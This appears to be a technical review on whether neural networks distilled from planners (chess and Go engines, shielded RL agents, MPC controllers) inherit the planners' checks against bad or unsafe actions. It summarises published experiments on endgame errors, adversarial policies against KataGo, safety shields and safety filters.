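When even this isn't enough, the network uses a cruder method that amounts to avoiding dead ends. For each connection, attention heads in the last two layers lower the score of the node it leads to and raise the score of the node it comes from. They skip the connections that leave the current node, so they don't lower its children's scores. Among those children, they raise the scores of only the ones that have children of their own, so the network prefers these. This is sound when the goal is far away, because a child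 with no children can't be on the path to it.

This network learned from correct paths, so its training is closer to distillation than the Sokoban agent's. It learned to score dead ends lower even though the labels only gave a different node as correct and never marked dead ends as bad. Imitation can therefore teach a network to reject bad options when that helps it match the labels. But the rejection is again only a lower relative score, and it covers only one step ahead. Brinkmann and colleagues describe it as a way for the network to make informed guesses on long paths, where their trees branch less and a guess is more often right.

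## What the network misses when the search is switched off

Comparing a network's play with and without its planner is a direct way to find out what the network hasn't absorbed from the planner. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Leela and AlphaZero in a single tournament, with three versions of each engine. The first used the policy head alone, and the second used a search of 400 simulations. The third used the value head to evaluate the position after every legal move and played the move with the best evaluation, which amounts to a search one move deep.

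| | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, rating | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, rating | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |

The Leela network is from T82, the same generation as the network Jenner and colleagues studied. A 566-point rating difference means that Leela with search should score about 96% against its own raw policy. Looking at the position after each move is enough to cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 11.4% to 4.1%.

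Ratings don't distinguish errors of strength from missing checks. In an error of strength, the network misjudges a move despite having the information to judge it correctly. A check is missing when the planner has a step that rejects the move and the network has no equivalent. More training or a larger network should reduce errors of strength, but may not supply a missing check.

### Endgames with known answers

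When few pieces are left, *endgame tablebases* give the result of perfect play in every position. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. They used every position in which the choice of move could change the result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The strong network they tested dates from 2021, so its error rates are now mainly of historical interest:

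| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, policy only | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Over these six endings, the trained policy made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search, and search removed 98.5% of those mistakes. A network from very early in training made mistakes in 10% of positions without search and 0.8% with a search of 400 simulations. The trained policy alone therefore made fewer mistakes than the early network did with search.

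Drawn positions are the best test of whether the network rejects bad moves, because no move wins and the only possible mistake is to choose one that loses. In many of the endings, the policy was more accurate in drawn positions than in won ones. The main exception was queen against rook, where draws are rare and the policy chose a losing move in about 2% of them. Searching with 400 simulations reduced this to about 0.03%. The policy had evidently learned to avoid most losing moves, but much less reliably where few positions required it.

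Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by how many moves away checkmate was. With search, all the remaining mistakes were in positions where checkmate was far away. Without search, the policy made more mistakes at distances that few positions share. We would expect this of a network that relies more on familiarity than calculation. But the counts of positions at each distance come from the tablebase, not from Leela's training games, so the link to training is a guess.

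Search helped in some positions but not in others. In one, the policy gave 10.7% to a queen move that only draws and 9.7% to one that wins. The value head rated the winning move much higher, and the search corrected the choice after a few simulations. In another, the value head rated a drawing king move at 0.91 and a winning one at 0.85, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to find the win. Elsewhere, the policy was right but a short search replaced its move with a worse one. In one of these positions, the engine returned to the right move only after about 2,700 simulations. Search relies on the value head to reject bad moves, so it can fail when the value head overrates one.

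*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later added endings with five pieces to the comparison. Leela's raw policy made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. These rates are higher than in the earlier study, but they don't show that Leela got worse, because the selection of endings was different and the researchers don't name the network. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, the policy threw away the win in 1.14% of won positions, and in about half of those White was already attacking the pawn. Winning there should take little calculation, so the cause may be that such lopsided positions are rare in training games.

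### A network that imitates Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues trained the network that rated 2895 against humans but 2299 against engines. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, at 50 milliseconds per move. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all, and it plays the move with the highest prediction. In the tournament, it finished 412 points below Stockfish 16.

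These labels contain more information about bad moves than Leela's do, because they give a separate value for every move the teacher would reject. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained smaller networks on 40 million data points each. One learned the values of moves, and another learned only which move the teacher preferred. The first was about 250 rating points stronger. The researchers suspect that labels with a probability for every move, as Leela's search provides, would close most of this gap.

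Chess masters who reviewed the large network's games found that it plays aggressively and often sacrifices pieces. When it lost to an engine, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In one game, its bishop captured a pawn on h3 and the opponent won the bishop by advancing a pawn to g4. This is the same kind of mistake as the queen's capture on b7 in the earlier example.

Humans seldom exploited such mistakes. In a reply to *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, one of the researchers reported that the network had lost 2 of 365 games against humans and had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz. A network can therefore earn a high rating against humans even if it is poor at rejecting bad moves.

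The masters' description is almost the opposite of what Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela, whose late layers favor cautious moves. The masters' description rests on impressions of selected games, but it is a reason not to assume that imitating a search always makes a network too cautious, or always too bold.

### Repeated positions and unfinished wins

This network also fails in two ways unrelated to how well it calculates. The first is that it cannot detect when a position has occurred for the third time, which allows a player to claim a draw. Its input includes the current board and a counter for the separate fifty-move rule, but not the earlier positions, so no network with this input could learn the repetition rule.

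Ruoss and colleagues worked around this with a small program outside the network. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program sets that move's estimated chance of winning to 50%. This makes the agent avoid the draw when winning and accept it when losing. But the program looks only one move ahead, so an opponent can still steer the game towards a forced repetition.

The second failure is that the agent sometimes doesn't finish a game it has already won. Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted its score c into a chance of winning:

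win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

The network learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% contained a move's winning chance. The top interval starts at 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns. Every forced checkmate also counts as 100%, however many moves it takes. Many moves in a completely won position therefore have the same label, and nothing in training favours the ones that make progress.

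In one game, the agent could force mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. The longer mate would do no harm if the agent carried it out, but the agent keeps no record of its plan. On the next turn it may switch to another, and each extra move is another chance to repeat a position or blunder. As a workaround, when the network gives its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agrees, Stockfish chooses among them. In effect, this restores the teacher's search for the part of the game that the network couldn't learn from the labels.

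The repetition rule depends on information missing from the student's input, and the conversion to intervals erased the difference between a quick mate and a slow one before training began. So neither gap in the student shows that imitation fails to copy a check that is present in the labels.

Leela is less exposed to the first problem, because its input includes earlier positions and, as Miłosz and colleagues describe, markers for repetition. But most of the look-ahead experiments can't show how it handles repetition, because they used the version that takes only the current board as input. Leela's developers have also added an output that predicts how many moves remain. The endgame studies don't measure whether Leela finishes its wins, because they count any move that preserves the win as correct, even if it makes no progress.

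### Stronger networks without search

Leela's raw policy has improved a great deal since 2021. Its older networks were convolutional, so each square exchanged information with its neighbours one step at a time. According to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), these networks often missed ideas that involve distant squares. The developers, quoted in Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post*, say that the raw policy of BT4, a transformer, is nearly 300 rating points stronger than that of their best convolutional network. Monroe and colleagues measured a similar gap, with ratings of 2374 for a transformer policy and 2096 for a convolutional one. The transformer's value head, used to compare every legal move, reached 2466.

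On this scale, the largest network that imitates Stockfish is rated 2299, so Leela's policy is stronger even though it evaluates only one position per move. Puzzle results are closer. Lc0 (2024) reported that BT4's policy solved more of the puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Monroe and colleagues found the Stockfish imitator slightly ahead on a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, at 94.2% against 93.5%.

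BT4 still often fails when the winning line is long. Miłosz and colleagues found that it solves only 58.0% of mates in exactly five and 60% of puzzles rated 2400 or more. When BT4 chose a wrong move, it ranked the right one second in 71% of positions and gave it a probability below 5% in only about 6%. A search can therefore often correct the policy quickly, as it does in the forgotten puzzles.

On the rare occasions when the network fails to choose a mate in one, it may still have detected the mate. In the position with a queen mate on h7 that Lin and colleagues edited, BT4 gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8%, higher than it gave the mate. They traced this to features that put too much weight on defending a pawn on g2.

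All of these puzzle results measure how well the network finds a good move, so they are evidence about its strength and not about its ability to reject bad moves. Puzzle accuracy can also rise while play in full games gets much worse. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 for 2,000 further steps on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on puzzles it had not seen rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, and on the hardest puzzles from 60% to 68%. But in full games its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored only about a fifth of the available points against the original network. When they instead trained BT4 for the same number of steps on games it played against itself without search, its puzzle accuracy improved by up to about one percentage point and its rating stayed close to the original or rose slightly.

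Their explanation is that puzzles are unlike the positions the network reaches in its own games. A more specific reason, which they did not test, may be that every puzzle contains a winning move, usually a forcing one, so a network trained only on puzzles is never penalised for expecting a tactic where there isn't one. It could become better at finding sound sacrifices but worse at rejecting unsound ones. Researchers could check this by counting the refuted captures and sacrifices in the games it lost. If most of the losses involve one, this would be a clear case of training that strengthens the value-seeking part of a network and damages its ability to reject bad moves.

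### Ladders in Go

The *ladder* is a well-known situation in Go where a simple but very long calculation decides whether a move is good. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker repeatedly reduces a group to one liberty, and the defender extends it by one stone each time. The group zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured, unless it first meets another of the defender's stones that lets it escape. A single stone on the far side of the board can therefore make an otherwise good attack fail badly.

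Reading a ladder to the end can take about 60 moves, xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders*. A program's search can follow the ladder move by move, or its policy network can judge from the current position whether the ladder works. Programs that learned Go from self-play were known for misreading ladders, and MikeKyle's *Deep learning and ladder blindness* describes them as blind to what happens at the end of long ones.

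The network handles part of the problem without the search. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) examined Leela Zero, the Go program from which Leela Chess Zero was adapted, and identified a very small set of components that causes the network's judgement of ladders. Training has therefore produced specialised components for a calculation that a planner would carry out step by step, much as head L12H12 specialises in moving information about later moves in chess. But the judgement these components produce may still be unreliable. To show that they replace the search's check, researchers would have to test them on ladders of different lengths, with and without a distant stone that changes the result.

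KataGo, a stronger Go program, uses ordinary code to find the stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. These stones are marked in an input to the network, which only has to learn how to use that information.

### A blind spot that the search shares

KataGo learns from its own search much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it. These adversaries could only make legal moves, but their own search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They play Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat them.

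The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was still behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hard-coded safety check. It let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it was certain to keep. The check made it impossible for KataGo to lose accidentally by passing, and it had little effect on KataGo's strength. Without search, the protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

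The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network miscounts the liberties of such a group. More search helped KataGo, but not nearly enough:

| Adversary | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
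|---|---|---|
| Passing trick | None | 99.9% |
| Passing trick, with an exact model of KataGo's search | 8 visits | 88% |
| Ring capture, passing rule in force | None | 100% |
| Ring capture, passing rule in force | 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| Ring capture, no passing rule | 10 million visits | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training KataGo on games against the adversary didn't remove the core weakness. The adversary's attack also works against other strong Go programs, and human experts have learned to use it without a computer's help.

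The search probably fails here because it relies on the network's evaluations. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it rates the moves that would save it as wasted, and the search gives them few visits. The error also recurs in almost every position that contains the ring, so averaging can't cancel it out as it can unrelated errors.

Comparing a raw policy with its own search would not reveal this weakness, because both lose. A network that imitated KataGo's search perfectly would learn the same blunder, since the search would visit that move most. Finding such errors requires an independent standard, such as an endgame tablebase or an opponent trained to exploit them. The search can refute bad moves, but it relies on the same estimates that make those moves look good, so an error in the estimates can also prevent the refutation. The passing rule did not depend on those estimates, and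 the new adversary had to find another way to win.

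## What happens to explicit safety constraints when a planner is imitated

KataGo's passing rule worked because it ran during every game, regardless of the network's estimates. Reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers build similar rules into other systems, and some have measured how a trained network behaves without them. Their experiments test constraints that override value, which the chess and Sokoban experiments could not do. However, many of the networks did not learn from a planner, so the results are limited evidence about distillation.

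### Shields as masks on actions

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define a shield, which blocks unsafe actions from outside the policy, through the *risk* of taking action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that could follow, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it. p(s′) is the chance of ending up in an unsafe state later, if the agent acts as safely as possible from s′ onwards. The shield allows every action whose risk is no higher than a threshold δ:

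allowed(s) = { a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ }

If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones. The shield needs a model of the environment to calculate risk, so it is a small planner that deals only with safety.

A shield can act as a mask on the policy. If π(a) is the policy's own probability for an action, the agent chooses from

π′(a) = π(a) / Σ π(b)

where the sum runs over the allowed actions b, and every blocked action gets zero. Suppose a policy gives three actions 67%, 24% and 9%, and the shield blocks the first. The agent then picks the second 73% of the time and the third 27%. The blocked action's raw score has no effect on these numbers, so training on the agent's choices in this state doesn't change that score. It could still be at 67% when training ends, and the agent would then take the unsafe action two times out of three as soon as someone removed the shield.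 Chess networks learn nothing about illegal moves for the same reason. In practice, a network uses the same weights in many states, so the score may drift up or down because of what it learns elsewhere.

### Removing the shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Each snake tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, and loses if it crashes into the other snake or itself. At each crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's chance of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocks the dangerous corridors.

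The team trained one agent to win by cutting off its opponent, which requires taking risks. In two of the four versions, the agent also lost 100 points for every action that the shield blocked, as much as for losing a game. After training, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
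| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield, the four agents are about equally good, and they lose only when the opponent finishes its apples first. Without it, the agent that never trained with a shield wins 43 fewer games, while the agent that trained under the strict shield without penalties wins 208 fewer. The penalties help, but even the better of the two penalised agents wins 94 fewer unshielded games than the agent that had to learn from its own crashes. A more cautious agent on another map gave the same ranking. Each row of the table seems to describe a single trained agent, so the differences among the three agents trained with a shield may be partly luck.

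Könighofer and colleagues attribute the result to what the agents experienced. Under a plain shield, an unsafe action never leads to a bad outcome, so it can look as good as a safe one. Penalties mark the action as bad, but the agent receives them at the entrance to a dangerous corridor, several steps before any crash. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this timing makes the purpose of the penalties harder to learn. The agent also never practises getting out of danger, because the shield keeps it from entering dangerous situations.

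*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result. It uses six grid tasks in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one, for example, the agent must reach a goal while avoiding patrolling robots. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of reaching the goal safely afterwards. In Sokoban, a shield like this would block every push that makes a level unsolvable.

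The shield was switched off after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or gradually, by applying it less and less often. Violations were counted as the number of episodes in which an agent broke the safety rule, averaged over the six tasks. After learning, agents that had never had a shield committed 1,023 violations, those that lost it suddenly 502, and those that lost it gradually 5. Agents that kept the shield never broke the rule. During training, the gradual method led to 27 violations, compared with 1,867 for the sudden switch.

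In this study, agents trained with a shield were safer after it was removed than agents that had never had one, the opposite of the result in *Snake*. This is probably because Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after removing the shield, whereas the *Snake* agents trained with it to the end. An agent that sometimes gets past the shield can learn from the consequences, while the shield still prevents most of the damage. Rewards were also so rare that unshielded agents often failed to learn the tasks at all, so part of the shielded agents' advantage may come from having found the goal early.

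Both experiments used reinforcement learning under a mask. A distilled network has one advantage, because a teacher that removes an action before searching gives that action a target probability of 0%, and training pushes the network towards that target. But like the shielded agents, the network never learns what would follow the action.

### A planner with hard limits

Model predictive control (MPC) is a widely used form of planning with explicit constraints. At every time step, the controller measures the current state x_0 and chooses N future inputs u_0, …, u_{N−1} that minimise

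Σ ℓ(x_k, u_k) + V_f(x_N)

subject to

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), x_k ∈ X, u_k ∈ U, x_N ∈ X_f

Here ℓ is the cost of one step, such as the distance from a target, V_f is the cost of the final state, and f is a model of how the system responds. X and U are the sets of allowed states and inputs. The plan must end in X_f, a set of states in which a simple, known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The planning controller applies only the first input of the plan, then measures the state and solves the problem again from there.

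This planner uses the costs to seek value and the sets to check safety. The controller rejects any plan that leaves X, however low its cost.

Solving a model predictive controller's optimisation problem can take too long for a fast machine such as a drone, so engineers train networks to copy the controller's answers. The usual training loss is the average squared difference between the network's control input and the controller's, and it doesn't include X, the set of allowed states. Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, review many such methods and note that a copy loses the controller's guarantees unless the method is designed to preserve them.

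Even a very accurate copy can break a constraint, because the best plan often goes right up to the limit. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40.5 metres from a wall. Its MPC controller brakes at the car's maximum, 5 metres per second squared, and stops after 40 metres. A copy that brakes 2% more gently needs 40.8 metres, so it hits the wall. It can't make up the difference later, since the original plan already used the full force of the brakes. The squared-error loss is the same for this 2% error as for a harmless 2% error on an empty road.

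*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) measured how often networks trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC) stay within its safety limits in two simulated systems. Each run started from a random state in which MPC had a safe solution. A network controlling a chemical reactor stayed within the limits in 99.9% of runs, but one flying a quadcopter near a wall did so in only 84.8%, even though it had learned from 9.6 million solved examples and the MPC it imitated already kept a margin for small input errors.

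They then restored the check outside the network. The network proposes a whole plan of ten inputs, and a short program simulates the plan and compares every state with the limits. If the plan breaks a limit, or scores worse than continuing the previous plan, the program keeps the previous plan and appends one step of the simple controller. With this check, both systems were safe in every run. In one example, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds. The unchecked quadcopter hit the wall 0.3 seconds later, while the checked one used the previous plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

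Checking a plan is much faster than finding one. For the quadcopter, the network and the check together took about 0.2 milliseconds, roughly a ten-thousandth of the time needed to solve the original problem. This makes it practical to move only the slow search for a good plan into the network and leave the safety check in ordinary code. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system and a safe plan to start from.

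### Small errors over many steps

A controller may act thousands of times in a single run, so even rare errors add up. If each step has an independent probability p of breaking a constraint, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps at 1%, p would have to be about 0.001%. So if every mismatch broke a constraint, a network that matched its teacher's safe choices 99.9% of the time could still be unsafe in most 1,000-step runs.

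Real steps are not independent. If the errors come from a few difficult states, many runs never reach those states, and fewer than 63% of runs will fail. But an error can also take the system to a state the teacher never visited, where the copy is more likely to make another error.

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives an example of a policy that was safe only for as long as its training runs lasted. The policy moves a cart to the right while balancing a pole on it, and the pole must stay within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Bastani trained it by reinforcement learning on runs of 200 steps. In new runs of that length, it was perfectly safe. When the runs lasted 1,000 steps, its measured safety fell to essentially zero, although it still moved the cart well. (Bastani defines this measure as the share of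 visited states that are safe. The first 200 steps alone should then have kept it at 20% or so, which suggests that the figure counts whole runs instead.)

Rare independent errors can't explain this collapse. Bastani tested 100 runs of 200 steps with no violations, so the chance of a violation at any step was probably below about 0.015%. At that rate, no more than about 14% of the longer runs should have failed. The policy must have been doing something that is harmless for 200 steps but causes failure later, such as letting the pole lean steadily further. Training gave it no reason to avoid this. It did not stay safe in unfamiliar states, even though the cart, the pole and the safety rule were unchanged.

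Bastani's remedy, *model predictive shielding*, adds a backup policy designed only to bring the cart and pole safely to rest. Before each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's action and then up to 100 steps of the backup policy. If the backup policy could still recover, the learned policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over until the learned policy is safe to use again. The combination was safe in all the long runs, though it was somewhat slower.

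### A margin large enough for the copy's errors

Instead of checking a copy while it runs, engineers can limit how far it can differ from its teacher. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, derive such a limit for every state x:

‖κ(x) − κ_NN(x)‖ ≤ (L_MPC + L_NN) × δ + ε

κ(x) is the input that the teacher chooses and κ_NN(x) the input that the copy chooses. ε is the copy's largest error on any training example, and δ is the greatest distance from any possible state to the nearest example. L_MPC and L_NN are *Lipschitz constants*, which state how much each controller's input can change for one unit of change in the state.

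Suppose both constants are 5, no state is more than 0.01 from an example, and the largest training error is 0.02. The copy then differs from the teacher by at most (5 + 5) × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12. If the teacher keeps the system safe even when each of its inputs is disturbed by up to 0.12, the copy will keep it safe too.

A copy that is safe for this reason doesn't need its own check, because its teacher stays far enough from the limits that the copy's errors don't take it past them. But the guarantee requires a lot of data. In a system with d state variables, halving the distance between examples takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples. The quadcopter has ten state variables, so its 9.6 million examples correspond to only about five values per variable, and halving the spacing would require nearly 10 billion examples.

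### Training a racing network to do without a filter

A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If C(x) is the set of safe actions in state x, the filter turns a proposed action u into

Π(u) = the action u′ in C(x) that minimises ‖u′ − u‖²

This replacement is a *projection* onto the safe set. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, asked whether training could make a network safe enough to drive a simulated racing car without the filter. An episode counts as a violation if the car leaves the permitted strip of track or turns more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

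The teacher is an MPC controller that drives fast but is often unsafe. Cao and Borrelli collected data with *DAgger*, a method that lets the network drive part of the time, asks the teacher what it would have done in the states the network reached, and adds the answers to the training data. They compared several ways of training:

| Driver | Filter while driving | Violating episodes | Lap time (seconds) |
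|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | No | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Teacher | Yes | 0% | 5.219 |
| Copy of the teacher | No | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Copy of the filtered teacher | No | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Copy with a penalty, at its best weight | No | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Copy with projection steps | No | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The filtered teacher never broke a limit, but the policy trained to imitate it broke one in 6.7% of episodes. Correct labels from a teacher with a working safety check were therefore not enough to make the imitating policy safe.

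A penalty adds the squared distance between the network's action and the safe set to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. Cao and Borrelli prove that no finite weight fully enforces the constraint when the teacher's preferred action lies outside the safe set. Suppose the teacher chooses 1.2 and the limit is 1. Minimising (u − 1.2)² + λ(u − 1)² gives

u = (1.2 + λ) / (1 + λ)

which is 1.1 for λ = 1, 1.02 for λ = 9 and 1.002 for λ = 99. The action approaches the limit but always stays slightly beyond it. Like the dispatcher who adds ten minutes for each low bridge, this kind of training puts a price on a violation without ruling it out. Larger weights also make training harder. In the racing task, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 increased violations from 5.8% to 20.7%.

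Cao and Borrelli's method trains the network for imitation and safety in separate steps. After each imitation step, it takes up to eight steps that only move the network's actions towards their projections, which it recalculates each time. Violations fell to 7 in 720 episodes, with no loss of speed. Four of the six training runs produced a network with no violations, and one produced five of the seven. Without recalculating the projections, there were 44 violations.

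Cao and Borrelli traced the improvement to the training data, not to the mechanism in the theory behind the method. The theory assumes that a correction mostly changes the actions that need correcting, but here about 90% of the change affected actions that were already safe. A new network trained by plain imitation on the final dataset from a run with projection steps violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% for one trained the same way on a dataset from a plain imitation run. Early in training, the projection steps changed where the network drove, and therefore which states the teacher labelled.

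### Keeping the filter as the last layer

*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that combines several of these remedies. The network copies an MPC controller that swings a rotating pendulum upright as fast as possible. Such controllers tend to switch abruptly between full force in opposite directions, so the error bound from Alsmeier and colleagues, which assumes gradual changes, fits them poorly. The network's last layer is a safety filter that projects each output onto the set of inputs that allow the system to stay within its limits indefinitely.

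The filter creates the same difficulty for training as a mask. It moves any raw network output beyond the limit back to the limit, so a slightly better or worse raw output gives the same result, and the imitation error gives no signal for improving it. De Baecke and colleagues therefore also penalise the raw output directly. Adding a penalty that rises steeply near the limit was not enough on its own, because it too gives no signal once the output is past the limit. The finished controller and the slow original each bring the pendulum upright from about 96% of starting states, though not always the same ones, and the network can run about 700 times as often.

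The team didn't test the network with the filter removed, so we can't tell how much of the constraint it learned from the penalties. The same problem applies to any system whose filter is always on, because a network that depends on the filter completely can behave like one that hardly needs it. Recording how often and by how much the filter changes the network's output would distinguish them.

Of these remedies, only a run-time check can protect a network in states that its training didn't cover. Penalties, projection steps and data from the network's own states all change its weights, so they add little computation at run time but guarantee nothing outside the training data. However, a run-time check needs an accurate model and must finish before the next action is due. A check that looks only a few steps ahead can let the system enter a situation with no safe way out, and frequent corrections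 can take the system far from the behaviour its designers intended. Cao and Borrelli still call a run-time filter a sensible fallback, even though their network needed one least.

### Imitating a tree search with constraints

The constrained planners closest to Leela's are tree searches that differ in where they apply the constraint. *Threshold UCT* (2024) describes an earlier design that ignores safety costs while building the tree and considers them only when picking the final action. A network trained on the visit counts of such a search would learn to prefer forbidden actions, like the queen's capture that a filter blocked after the search. The paper's own algorithm also considers costs during the search. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) deletes unsafe actions from the tree and corrects the statistics above them, so its visit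 counts would contain only safe actions.

*ConstrainedZero* (2024) extends an AlphaZero-style planner for uncertain environments with a third network output, which estimates the probability of failure. The search uses this estimate to keep the risk below a target level. Chess labels distinguish a refuted move from a merely inferior one only by value, while this network has separate training data for failure. That makes it a better candidate for learning a real safety check. However, the constraint is still applied in the search, so nothing in the design would force the policy output to take the failure estimate into account if it were run alone.

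Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues come close to a direct test of distillation in *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023). Their tree search receives safety advice from *model checking*, a method that calculates exactly which actions are safe in a mathematical model of the game. Because this calculation is slow, they trained networks to imitate either the advice or the whole search, and tested them on *Pac-Man* and on a game in which a robot crosses a slippery frozen lake. They looked for situations where the network and its teacher disagreed, and added these to the training data.

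The imitated advice is meant to earn about as much reward as the exact advice in a fraction of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that average error on a test set is a poor measure of this, because a policy may be right almost all the time and wrong at the crucial moments. In their version of *Pac-Man*, eating a food pill earns 10 points and touching a ghost loses 500, so one such mistake cancels the reward for 50 pills. They therefore judged their networks by simulating whole games.

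### Behaviour without a mechanism

The studies of shields, MPC and racing measured only what the networks did, and none used probes or interventions to look for a learned check. A high violation rate could mean that a network has no check, that its check is too inaccurate, or that it detects the danger but gives more weight to the reward. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the racing network could have learned to recognise unsafe actions, or it could have learned a line around the track on which the action it prefers is seldom unsafe.

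The filter's correction rate in the racing study favours the second explanation. Throughout training, the filter corrected the network's action in 6% to 7.5% of the states that Cao and Borrelli sampled for the safety steps. If the network had been learning to apply the filter's rule, this share should have fallen. The filter is stricter than the limits used to count violations, so many of the corrected actions may have been harmless. Even so, the network seems to have become safer mainly by avoiding states where it would need the filter. Starting the car in those states with the filter off would test this.

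The *Snake* agents' networks would be good ones to examine because the shield calculates a risk for every corridor, which gives researchers an exact label for a probe. They could train the probe on an agent that learned from its own crashes and on one that learned under the shield, and compare how well each network represents the danger. They could then edit each network's representation so that it represents a safe corridor as dangerous. If the first agent began to avoid the corridor and the second didn't, this would be evidence that the shield had kept the second agent from learning its own check. To find out whether the first agent has a constraint or only assigns a low value to crashing, they could add more and more apples to the corridor and see whether the agent eventually entered.
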